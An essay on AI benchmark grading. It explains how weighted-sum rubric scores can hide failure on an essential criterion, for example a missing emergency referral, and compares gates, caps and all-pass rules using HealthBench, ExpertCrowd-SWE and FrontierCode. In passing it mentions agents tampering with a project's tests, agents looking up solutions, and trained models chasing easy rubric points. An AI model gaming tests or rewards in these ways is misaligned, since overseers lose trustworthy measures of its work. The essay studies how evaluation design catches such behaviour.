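# Rubric scores that hide failure on the essential criterion

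## How rubric scores are built and how they can hide a failure

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a piece of work. Examiners have long used rubrics for essays and practical tests, which can't be marked with an answer key alone. AI developers adopted them for much the same reason. A program can check the solution to an equation, but it cannot judge the quality of a legal memo or a reply to a worried patient. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to educational measurement and describes it as turning implicit judgements of quality into explicit statements that different graders can check separately.

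A criterion is one such statement, which the grader judges on its own, usually as met or not met. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software that also accepts ordered scales and unordered categories, and converts the chosen option into a number between 0 and 1. Yes/no criteria can work at large scale. HealthBench, a medical benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems), has 48,562 of them, all written by physicians.

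Comparing a dozen systems on thousands of criteria requires many verdicts, so benchmarks often use an LLM judge, a large language model that reads an answer and a criterion and decides whether the answer meets it. These judges make mistakes. In *LifeSearch*, a benchmark of research reports on everyday and professional questions, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared eleven judge configurations with expert verdicts on 402 criteria. The best agreed with the experts about 84% of the time. The remaining verdicts were either false fails, where the judge marks a met criterion as missed, or false passes, where it marks a missed criterion as met. The experts themselves disagreed at first on 65 of the 402 criteria. Even if every verdict were correct, a benchmark would still need a rule for combining them.

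### From verdicts to a score

An aggregation rule turns the separate verdicts into one result. The usual rule is a weighted sum. The author of the rubric gives each criterion a weight, which is the number of points it carries, and the weighted score is the points earned divided by the points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the statement holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. Faults have negative weights, so an answer for which the statement "recommends a drug the patient is allergic to" holds has $v_i = 1$ and loses points. Only positive weights enter the denominator, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores 1. An answer that earns 30 of 50 points and commits one five-point fault scores 25/50, or 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch also clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, so an answer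 that loses more points than it earns scores 0.

A criterion's weight may not reflect how much it matters. In *LifeSearch*, annotators give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. They also label it MUST HAVE or NICE TO HAVE, but the label appears only in the judge's instructions. The weighted sum doesn't use the label, so a report that misses a must-have loses only that criterion's points.

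An answer that fails one criterion can make up the lost points on others, which is called compensation. This is harmless among minor criteria, but it does damage when the failed criterion is essential, meaning that failing it makes the work unfit for its purpose, whatever else the work gets right. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example in which two answers name the capital of France. One correctly says Paris. The other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing, so it scores higher when all the criteria have equal weight.

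*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a real example from medicine. A model trained on a weighted sum of criterion scores answered a prompt that called for an emergency referral, but the instruction to call 911 first appeared 2,165 characters into its answer. The surrounding advice earned points on individual criteria.

### Rules that limit compensation

A gate is a criterion whose failure fails, zeroes or caps the whole score. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, put the zero and the cap into one formula for their benchmark of 100 programming tasks. With $S$ for the weighted sum:

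$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any gate fails} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{otherwise, if a blocker fails} \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, an AI agent that tampers with a project's own tests can score zero. An agent whose code lacks an essential property keeps its points only up to the cap $\kappa$, which might be 0.60.

Benchmarks define "blocker" differently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a failed blocker caps the score, while in FrontierCode, another programming benchmark, it gives zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Designers also disagree on whether passing a gate should earn points. In *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers long professional projects, fatal gates carry no weight and are separate from the sum. Mind2Web 2, a benchmark for web research, gives zero if any critical check fails and otherwise averages the non-critical checks, as *PPT-Eval* (2026)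 describes it. *PPT-Eval*, a test of agents on PowerPoint tasks, uses a softer formula in which the critical checks set the score and failures on the rest can subtract at most 30 percentage points. Gates can also account for partial success. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the content reward falls to zero if one essential criterion scores below half or if the answer only partly satisfies two.

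Under all-pass grading, the strictest method, work passes only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. Harvey, a legal AI company, uses it for a benchmark of more than 1,200 legal tasks. One task, a review of a $458 million acquisition, has 57 criteria. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) gives the rationale: a deal memo that catches eight of ten material risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could wreck the transaction. *GDP.xlsx* (2026) also ranks models on professional workbooks by the share of attempts that meet every criterion, with about 11 criteria per task. Some of its criteria are prohibitions, which an empty answer would meet. If a weighted sum gave points for those criteria, an empty answer would earn credit. It earns none under all-pass grading, because every rubric in the benchmark also has a criterion that requires some content.

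In holistic judgement, the judge gives one verdict on the work as a whole rather than computing it from separate verdicts. The judge may still have the rubric, but its items no longer have fixed weights.

### A worked example

In an invented case, a user tells a medical chatbot that one side of their face is drooping and their speech is slurred, both classic signs of a stroke. The rubric has 50 points, 10 of them for the essential criterion.

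| Criterion (invented) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now (essential) | 10 | missed | met |
| Names stroke as a possible cause | 8 | met | met |
| Mentions other possible causes, such as Bell's palsy | 8 | met | missed |
| Asks when the symptoms began | 6 | met | met |
| Lists further warning signs, such as weakness in one arm | 6 | met | missed |
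| Warns against eating or drinking before a clinician checks swallowing | 6 | met | missed |
| Uses plain, calm language | 6 | met | met |
| Points earned | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Answer A is thorough and ends by suggesting a doctor's appointment later in the week. Answer B is a few sentences long.

| Aggregation rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 80% | 60% |
| Gate that zeroes the score | 0% | 60% |
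| Gate that caps the score at 50% | 50% | 60% |
| All-pass grading | fail | fail |

A clinician would want Answer B sent, because stroke treatment depends on speed and a user who follows Answer A may lose days. Answer B omits some information, but the ambulance crew can supply it.

The weighted sum wrongly scores Answer A far above Answer B, while both gates correctly rank B higher. All-pass grading correctly rejects A but gives no reason to prefer B. That may be acceptable when a company is deciding whether to release a product, but it doesn't help someone who must choose between these two replies. A holistic judge who thinks like the clinician will choose B, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the judge will think that way.

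There is also some reason to doubt the safe answer's scores. If the seven criteria were simple equal checks, Answer B would score 50% under the Mind2Web 2 rule and 85% under the *PPT-Eval* formula, while Answer A would score zero under both. B scores higher than A either way, but its own score varies by 35 points depending on the rule.

### How much weight would be enough

The obvious fix is to give the essential criterion a larger share of the points, $s$. Ignoring penalties for now, an answer that meets every other criterion but misses this one scores $1 - s$, so it passes if the pass mark is $1 - s$ or lower. In the invented rubric, $s$ is 0.2, so Answer A would pass at a pass mark of 80%. Such an answer fails only if $s > 1 - t$, where $t$ is the pass mark. With a pass mark of 70%, the essential criterion must hold more than 30% of the points.

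Long rubrics with equal weights fall far short of that. With 22 criteria, each is worth about 4.5% of the points, so an answer that fails only the essential one scores about 95.5%. With 57 equally weighted criteria, the number in Harvey's acquisition task, it would score about 98.2% under a plain sum.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured "failure score retention", the share of the score that an answer keeps when it fails exactly one core criterion and meets all the others. They used 60 rubrics that human experts wrote for two AI benchmarks, and counted a criterion as core if most of a panel of five LLM-simulated experts rated it essential. Mean retention was 0.950 in the worst case, where the failed criterion was the core criterion with the least weight in each rubric. The core criteria together held 83.5% of the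 points on average. So the rubric writers put most of the weight on what the panel rated essential, but they spread it over so many criteria that missing at least one of them usually lowered the score only slightly. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the heavier weights tended to be on criteria that the panel rated less essential.

The essential criterion needs even more weight if every answer that meets it is to outrank every answer that misses it. The worst answer that meets it meets nothing else and scores $s$, while the best answer that misses it scores $1 - s$. The ranking therefore holds only if $s > 1 - s$, so $s$ must exceed one half. In the stroke rubric, the call to emergency services would need more than 40 points, because the other criteria total 40.

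The problem gets worse when there are several essential criteria. Suppose there are $k$ of them, each with share $a$ of the points. An answer that meets all of them and nothing else scores $ka$, while an answer that misses just one can reach $1 - a$. The first answer is sure to score higher only if $a > 1/(k+1)$. Two essential criteria therefore need more than two-thirds of the points together, and three need more than three-quarters. At such weights the sum behaves much like a gate, and few points remain for grading anything else.

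Penalties can partly fix this problem. If the rubric also takes 15 points off for advising the user to wait, Answer A drops to 25 of 50 and falls behind Answer B. But the rubric's author has to foresee that fault, and the penalty doesn't apply to an answer that leaves out emergency services without advising the user to wait.

A cap can still rank answers in the wrong order. A third invented answer gives the emergency instruction but earns only 10 of the other 40 points. It scores 40%, while Answer A, which fails the essential criterion, scores 50% after the cap. When $s$ is no more than one half, a cap guarantees the right order only if it is below $s$, which is 20% here. A gate that sets the score to zero avoids this problem as long as the essential criterion carries some points and the rubric has no penalties.

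All of these are worst cases. Real answers that meet an essential criterion rarely fail everything else, and a model that misses it may well do badly on the rest too, which would lower the weighted score anyway. The algebra shows how misleading a score can be, but not how often real answers receive such scores.

### Averaging across tasks

Benchmarks then average a second time, across tasks. Wang and colleagues compute a weighted score for each of their 203 tasks and take the plain mean, so every task counts equally however many criteria it has. A model could average 90% on a benchmark of 100 tasks in several ways. It could lose a tenth of the points on each task for minor faults such as a missing date, or do 90 tasks perfectly and score zero on the other ten. If the essential criterion carries a tenth of the points on each task, the model could also miss it on all 100 and meet every other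 criterion, and none of its answers would be usable.

Two benchmarks publish enough detail to break such a mean into its parts. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests 16 models on 223 professional tasks and scores an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. The best model met every mandatory criterion on only 27.9% of tasks, but answers that did so scored about 83% on average across models. The highest mean score, 22.6%, hides this split and on its own could describe mediocre work throughout. Answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria, so a plain sum would have given credit to a good deal of polished work on the wrong problem.

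*ExpertCrowd-SWE* shows the opposite pattern, with partial work in nearly every run. Its four lowest-scoring models average between 32.2% and 40.0%, yet only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs earn full credit. Reading 40% as four completed tasks in ten would overstate the completion rate by a factor of ten or more. Vrdoljak and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that pass/fail grading would put these four models within about three points of each other and hide a real difference between them.

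Pass rates are also averages, sometimes over judges as well as tasks. Harvey's final score is the mean of the pass rates from two LLM judges, as Vals AI explains, so a task that only one judge passes counts as half a success.

### Three positions

Some people would keep the weighted score and improve the weights, because partial credit preserves information that a pass/fail result discards. Others would make the essential criteria compulsory, because good advice cannot make up for a missing call to emergency services. A third group would have someone judge the work as a whole, because the importance of a fault often depends on the rest of the answer and a list fixed in advance cannot cover every combination. Some of the disagreement is about purpose, since a researcher comparing two weak models needs something different from a hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot answer patients. Much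 of the rest could be tested. How often do high scores hide an essential failure? Can experts agree beforehand on which criteria are essential, and can a judge apply them accurately enough, given that one mistaken fail would reject a good answer? Do people who judge the whole work catch failures that the sum misses, or do they add errors? When developers train a model on the score, does it learn to meet the essential criteria or to collect easier points elsewhere?

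## The case for weighted scores

People who defend weighted scores first argue that pass/fail grading ignores partial progress. An agent that completes seven of eight steps gets the same failing grade as one that completes none. When most systems fail most tasks, a developer can't tell from pass rates which system is close to working and which has barely begun. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, for example, partial credit separates four models that would nearly tie under pass/fail grading.

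*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) shows how much partial success a pass/fail grade can leave out. The benchmark tests agents on a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps hold one fictional owner's data. Each of its 133 tasks has 4 to 13 criteria. An LLM judge gives every run an overall pass or fail, and a separate score records the share of criteria met. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 working from screenshots and a text description of the on-screen controls, passed 52% of the tasks but met 81% of the criteria on average. The share of runs that met every criterion stayed within about two points of the pass rate. If the runs that met every criterion were the ones that passed, the failed runs must have met about 60% of their criteria on average.

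Developers learn even more from partial credit when a system is weak. Qwen3.5, a small open model, passed 12.8% of the tasks with a mean criterion score of 0.33. When the researchers replaced its taps and swipes with purpose-built tools for each app, the pass rate rose to 24.8% and the criterion score to 0.683. The agent still fails most tasks, but the criterion score shows that it now completes about two-thirds of the average task, so the developer should look at the parts it misses.

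The same scores help to sort failures by cause. Of 422 failed runs by the five stronger models, 51% used up their 50 permitted steps, 23% stopped early with at least two-thirds of the criteria met, and 26% stopped early with fewer met. An agent that stops when the job is nearly done needs a different fix from one that stops well short. The user is no better off in either case, though, and Jang and colleagues keep the pass rate as their main result.

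Defenders of weighted scores also worry about the judge's errors. On a rubric of 11 equally weighted criteria, one false fail lowers a good answer's summed score by about 9 points out of 100, but fails the whole answer under all-pass grading. If the judge wrongly fails each met criterion 5% of the time, independently, a flawless answer passes all 11 only 57% of the time, while its summed score drops by 5 points on average.

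A weighted sum protects against random judging errors, which partly cancel, but a lenient judge inflates every sum. Jang and colleagues tested a judge that looked at each screenshot separately. Its mean criterion score was 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human annotators, and it made 188 false passes, compared with 79 for a judge that reviewed whole runs.

A sum can also misrank two close answers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, give the example of an anxious user who asks how to handle an interview. A warm, practical reply scores 3/5 and a curt one 4/5, because the judge credits the curt reply with an empathetic tone. To address this, they give the judge six paraphrases of each criterion and put less weight on verdicts that change with the wording. This reduces noise, but it could also reduce the weight of an essential criterion just because it is hard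 to judge.

### The argument from linear models

An older argument for sums comes from research on prediction. In a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges with simple formulas that add up the same information. A "proper" linear model takes its weights from a statistical fit to past cases, while an "improper" one uses guessed or equal weights.

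In one of Dawes's data sets, judges predicted the grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A sum with equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that fitted weights achieved on new cases. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at and knowing whether higher or lower values are better, but bad at combining the information consistently. Fitted weights are consistent, but they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample.

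The argument is attractive when applied to rubrics. Physicians choose the criteria and mark each as a merit or a fault, which is the part experts do well. A weighted sum then combines the criteria, and its weights don't have to be exactly right.

A little algebra shows why. Suppose a rubric has $K$ criteria that vary equally from answer to answer and are uncorrelated. The correlation between the equal-weight score and a score with weights $w_i$ is then

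$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sqrt{K \sum_i w_i^2}}$$

With 11 criteria, doubling the weight of one gives a score that correlates with the equally weighted score at $r = 0.97$, so the two are almost the same. Positive correlations among the criteria generally bring them even closer.

If modest changes of weight hardly alter the scores, they hardly alter which failures the scores hide, so they do little to fix the masking problem. For an essential criterion to outrank all the others combined, it needs more than half the points, which here means a weight above 10 when the others each have a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, the correlation with the original score has already fallen to 0.57, so a designer can't put one criterion first and still have a sum that is robust to its weights.

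Psychologists also knew that linear rules have exceptions. Paul Meehl, whose work in the 1950s began the comparisons between experts and formulas, described a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If the man has just broken his leg, that fact overrides all the others. Hillel Einhorn argued in 1970 that some decisions follow a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to reach a minimum on every attribute. Dawes and Meehl later warned that experts who are allowed to look for exceptions tend to see too many.

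A missing instruction to call an ambulance is a broken-leg case that a rubric writer can describe in advance, so the warning about experts improvising exceptions has less force here. Dawes's evidence also comes from correlations across many people, which rare events barely affect. If 98% of answers meet an essential criterion, results on that criterion hardly vary, and a score could track expert opinion closely while misjudging every answer in the other 2%. Dawes could also check the formulas against grades that the students later received, whereas there is usually no later outcome against which to check a rubric score.

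### How HealthBench adds up a score

Weighted sums became prominent in AI evaluation when tasks grew too large to expect complete success. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Its rubrics are trees with 8,316 pass/fail checks in total at the tips, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. The best agent in the original tests scored 21%, while all-pass grading would have given every agent zero. A tree can also give an essential check very little weight. If a check carries a quarter of the weight at each of three levels, it is worth 1.6% of the total.

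HealthBench followed a month later. It has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, and the model under test must write the next reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The median rubric has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults such as unsafe advice. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria are true of the reply. The score follows the usual weighted-sum formula, and *ClinConsensus* calls this scoring "compensatory".

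OpenAI averages these scores over all the conversations and clips only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1. A single reply can therefore score below zero and cancel points that the model earned elsewhere. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula for 2,756 cases from online medical communities but clips each case separately. A reply that scores −40% before clipping counts as −40% in the HealthBench average and as zero in the LiveMedBench average. Clipping each case stops a disastrous reply from cancelling points earned on other cases, but it also gives that reply the same score as a merely useless one.

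Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation and depend on the views of the physicians who wrote them. To reduce this dependence, OpenAI also wrote 34 consensus criteria, which cover important behaviour such as promptly sending people to a doctor in an emergency. A consensus criterion applies to a conversation only if several physicians agreed that it belonged there. HealthBench Consensus is a separate score based on these criteria.

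In a chart of seven of its own models from 2025 and earlier, OpenAI reports full HealthBench scores from 32.0% to 67.2%, but consensus scores from 88.7% to 96.5%. Defenders of the full score can point to its wider spread, which makes models far easier to tell apart. But the two scores don't always rank models in the same order. The model o3 beats gpt-5-main on the full benchmark, 59.8% to 54.3%, and loses on the consensus criteria, 92.8% to 94.3%. The second gap is small, but it concerns the behaviour that physicians most agreed on, and a buyer who looked only at the full score would miss it. The consensus score is also an average, so 94.3% doesn't mean that 94.3% of replies were free of serious faults.

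OpenAI checked the judge by comparing its verdicts on the consensus criteria with physicians' verdicts. It used macro F1, which scores the judge separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so that a judge can't do well by marking everything as met. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, which *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses as a yardstick for its own judges. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the agreement as similar to that between doctors. This result is reassuring about the consensus criteria, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of one-off criteria in the full score, which the check did not cover.

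*HealthBench Professional*, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the weighted sum but changes most of the rest of the benchmark. The conversations are now clinicians' own chats with ChatGPT, covering advice on care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise each rubric over three phases. About a third of the conversations are deliberate attempts to make the model fail, and OpenAI chose the full set partly for difficulty. As *InclusionMed* (2026) notes, the benchmark has only 525 cases and adjusts scores for length. On a 100-point scale, a reply loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points.

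The length adjustment addresses the real problem that a model can raise a summed score by mentioning everything. But a short reply can still make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting several minor ones.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own replies, with unlimited time and web access. These scored 43.7, against 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 for the plain GPT-5.4 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The rubrics probably give points for a thoroughness that doctors don't usually aim for, which is a more plausible explanation than that most of what careful specialists write is unfit to send. A defender of weighted scores would accept this and say that the score is for comparing systems and was never meant to have a pass mark. That is fair as long as nobody uses the score to decide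 whether a reply is good enough.

### Giving the essential criterion more weight

The standard response to the masking problem is to give more important criteria more points, and benchmark designers already do this. Yan and colleagues reserve the extreme weights of +10 and −10 for details on which a patient's life may depend. Their rubrics have only about six criteria per case, so one such criterion can substantially affect the score. But in a hypothetical case with one criterion worth 10 points and five worth 5 each, a reply that misses only the life-critical criterion still earns 71% of the points.

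Sharma and colleagues go further and build the distinction between mandatory and optional criteria into the weights. *ResearchRubrics* tests research agents on 101 questions, each with 20 to 43 criteria. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory criterion, without which the answer is "fundamentally flawed or incorrect". Weights of −4 and −5 are for errors that make an answer harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Criteria weighted from −3 to 3 are optional. The formula adds mandatory and optional criteria together, so in an invented rubric with ten mandatory criteria at 5 points and sixteen optional ones at 2, an answer that fails one mandatory criterion and meets all the others scores 94%.

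The labels are still useful because they let the researchers report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately. Across most aspects of quality, the agents failed mandatory criteria more often than optional ones. The exception was requirements that the user had left unstated, where optional criteria made up most of the failures. Sharma and colleagues conclude that an overall score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps in the core of an answer, or solid work that lacks polish. A benchmark can keep its weighted sum and also publish the breakdown that distinguishes these cases. That may be the best version of the case for weighted scores, though it means accepting that the sum alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy an agent.

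*ResearchRubrics* also gives reason for caution about partial credit within a criterion. The judges could mark a criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, with half the points for the middle verdict. With these three verdicts, their agreement with human experts was between 0.53 and 0.57 macro F1. When the researchers counted partial satisfaction as failure, agreement rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. Some of that gain comes from having fewer categories to confuse. But the three agents ranked in the same order either way (the best scored 67.7% with half points and 61.5% without), so the half points added little to the comparison. A sum of yes/no verdicts already gives partial credit across the rubric.

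### Two tests of better weights

If people give essential criteria too little weight, a model might find better weights. Yang and colleagues, who gave the example of the polite answer with the wrong capital of France, asked GPT-4.1 to compare criteria two at a time and pick the more important one for the user's request. The model saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same criterion both times. They then looked for weights whose ratios fit all the comparisons together, using the principal eigenvector of the comparison matrix. If the comparisons contradicted each other too much, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the model repeated them.

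They tested the weights on six sets of answer pairs. Depending on the pair, the better answer was the one people preferred, the one that was factually correct, or the one that followed precise instructions. They measured pairwise preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged the criteria once, and every weighting method used the same verdicts.

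| Test set | Equal weights | LLM sets weights directly | Discount for overlapping criteria | Pairwise importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

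The new weights beat equal weights on every set, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Asking an LLM to write the weights directly gave almost no improvement and made results worse on two sets. Another method gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to move together and ignores how important each criterion is. It still gains 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the full method, so much of the available improvement can come from not counting the same merit twice.

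The gains also depend on the judge. With four other judges, the results ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.6. Yang and colleagues chose the method's settings separately for each test set, which may inflate the results. They also warn that in fields such as healthcare, the model may fail to identify which criteria matter most.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, were more sceptical, concluding that the design of the criteria matters more than the arithmetic. They held the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only how they added up the verdicts, using two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-GA and Llama3.1-405B-Instruct. Arranging the criteria in a tree, discounting overlap, or doing both left accuracy between 71.3% and 73.3%. The tree did slightly worse than a flat list under both judges. On the flat list, the discount lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with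 one judge and raised it by 0.3 points with the other.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Qian and colleagues' flat list was already weighted, because a model had rated each criterion's importance from 1 to 5. They tested whether anything more elaborate improves on such ratings. Both studies used preference pairs from RubricBench, so their results can be roughly compared. On RubricBench, Yang and colleagues found that discounting overlap beat directly assigned weights by only 0.2 points, also a negligible gain. Only pairwise comparison of importance clearly did better, and Qian and colleagues did not try it. So careful weights probably help a little, and crude ones are nearly as good as each other, much as Dawes would have expected.

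Neither result shows that better weights stop an essential failure from hiding. In Yang and colleagues' method, a criterion that wins a comparison should get $\alpha$ times the weight of the loser, where $\alpha$ is a fixed ratio. If one criterion beats all the others and the others tie, its share of the points is

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + K - 1}$$

With 11 criteria and $\alpha = 2$, the essential criterion carries 17% of the total weight, so an answer that fails only that criterion still scores 83%. It carries more than half the weight only when $\alpha$ exceeds 10. Yang and colleagues report that accuracy improves once $\alpha$ reaches 2 and stays about level as $\alpha$ rises further, even though higher values give the essential criterion far more influence over the score.

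Overall accuracy can hide failures on an essential criterion, probably in part because they are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answer pairs, the more polished answer fails an essential criterion in 20. One scoring rule judges all 20 of those pairs wrongly and 780 of the others correctly. Another judges all 20 correctly and 760 of the others correctly. Both rules are 78% accurate, but only the second would be safe to rely on in an emergency. Fixing all 20 errors could raise a rule's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, while judging tone and formatting better could raise it by 4 without fixing any of them.

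Preference accuracy also measures only how a rule orders two answers. When both omit the emergency instruction, a rule gets full credit for choosing the better-written one. If the people who labelled the pairs overlooked an omission, a rule that catches it loses accuracy for disagreeing with them.

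## The case for criteria that must be met

Supporters of gates think that no set of weights can solve this problem, because a sum is the wrong way to combine an essential criterion with the others. In a sum, a merit earns the same points whatever else is true of the work. But clear comments in a database script are worth nothing to a company if the script deletes its customers' records. The value of the other merits depends on the essential one, so a gate that zeroes the score multiplies where a weighted score adds:

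$$\text{score} = g \times S$$

Here $S$ is the weighted sum, and $g$ is 1 if the work meets every essential criterion and 0 otherwise. Medical examiners reason similarly when they make certain steps of a clinical examination compulsory.

One reply is that someone can often repair the failure, and then the rest of the work keeps its value. That depends on whether anyone notices. In an invented case, a patch (a proposed change to a program) saves a team five hours of work but contains a serious bug. If the reviewer spots the bug, the fix takes one hour. If not, cleaning up the damage takes 50. When the reviewer has a chance $q$ of spotting it, the expected saving in hours is

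$$5 - q - 50(1 - q) = 49q - 45$$

This is positive only if $q$ is above about 0.92, so a team whose reviewer catches nine such bugs in ten would be better off without the patch, however good the rest of it is. If the damage took only four hours to clean up, the patch would be worth having even with no review. The case for a gate is therefore strong only when a failure does a lot of damage and is hard to see.

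### Capping the score

The mildest way to enforce an essential criterion is to cap the score at a set level when the criterion isn't met. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, a failed blocker caps the score, for example at 60%, and a failed gate reduces it to zero. Vrdoljak and colleagues kept partial credit to tell their weaker models apart. They added blockers because partial credit alone would let a change that lacks an essential property earn a high score from the other criteria.

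Of 3,495 runs, 274 (7.8%) lost points to a cap and 80 (2.3%) failed a gate. Capped runs lost 21 to 27 points on average, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the leader at 67.3%, would have scored 3.7 points higher without the two rules, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have gained 1.1.

A cap can lower strong models' scores more because it doesn't affect a run that scores below it. This is also the main weakness of a cap. An agent that fails a blocker and earns 45% keeps the 45%, so its score looks the same as that of an agent that met the blocker but did less of the rest. Blockers may therefore have failed more often than the 7.8% suggests.

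Vrdoljak and colleagues write that the ranking would be the same without these rules, but their figures imply one change. Adding back the lost points lifts Grok 4.6 from last place, at 32.2%, to fifth, at 35.1%, ahead of Qwen 3.8 Max at 34.7% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 33.6%. The three models' published scores are too close to separate statistically, so the change hardly matters for the leaderboard. It does suggest that Grok, which had the most zeroed runs of any model (18 out of 500), came last partly because it broke the compulsory rules more often.

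### Scoring zero

Only 14 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks have a gate that zeroes the score, so the 80 zeroed runs are about one in six of the runs on those tasks. Some of them, including those of Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash, would have scored almost nothing even without the gate. The zeroed runs of Opus 5.5 would have averaged 43%. On one task, about cancelled jobs in the software library Asynq, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model than Opus overall, averaged 75.6%.

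FrontierCode gives a patch zero, rather than a capped score, if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, launched the benchmark in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. The blockers test for those faults, which can concern speed or the size of a change as well as correctness. Readability and similar criteria are non-blockers, which affect the score only if the patch passes every blocker.

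If a criterion that must be met is badly written, it does more harm than a badly written criterion that only adds points to a total, because it can reject good work outright. The maintainers therefore each tried to pass their own rubrics with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution. They then each wrote a valid solution unlike the original to see whether the rubric would wrongly fail it.

One task is to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that a C++ program should use to print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error stream. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker, so the patch scored the same as no patch.

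The failure does little damage and takes a minute to repair, so its severity is a poor reason for a zero. The zero makes sense only because Lu and colleagues set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch as it stands, and here the maintainer would not.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces the current version, which has 43% more blocking criteria and puts more emphasis on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the user has mentioned only one place. A half-fixed bug is a better reason for a zero than an awkward warning message, because the user may believe the bug is gone.

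| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to about 28, so strict grading evidently doesn't have to put every model's score in the same narrow range near zero. The extra blockers may not be the main cause of the wider gap, though, because the tasks also became larger, and their reference solutions now change 89% more lines of code on average.

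A rule that sets the score to zero can also apply to the agent's conduct. In version 1.1, according to Epoch AI, a run scored zero if the agent had looked up a source that contained the solution. No weight on code quality could penalize this reliably, since a copied solution may be excellent code.

### A vote on safety

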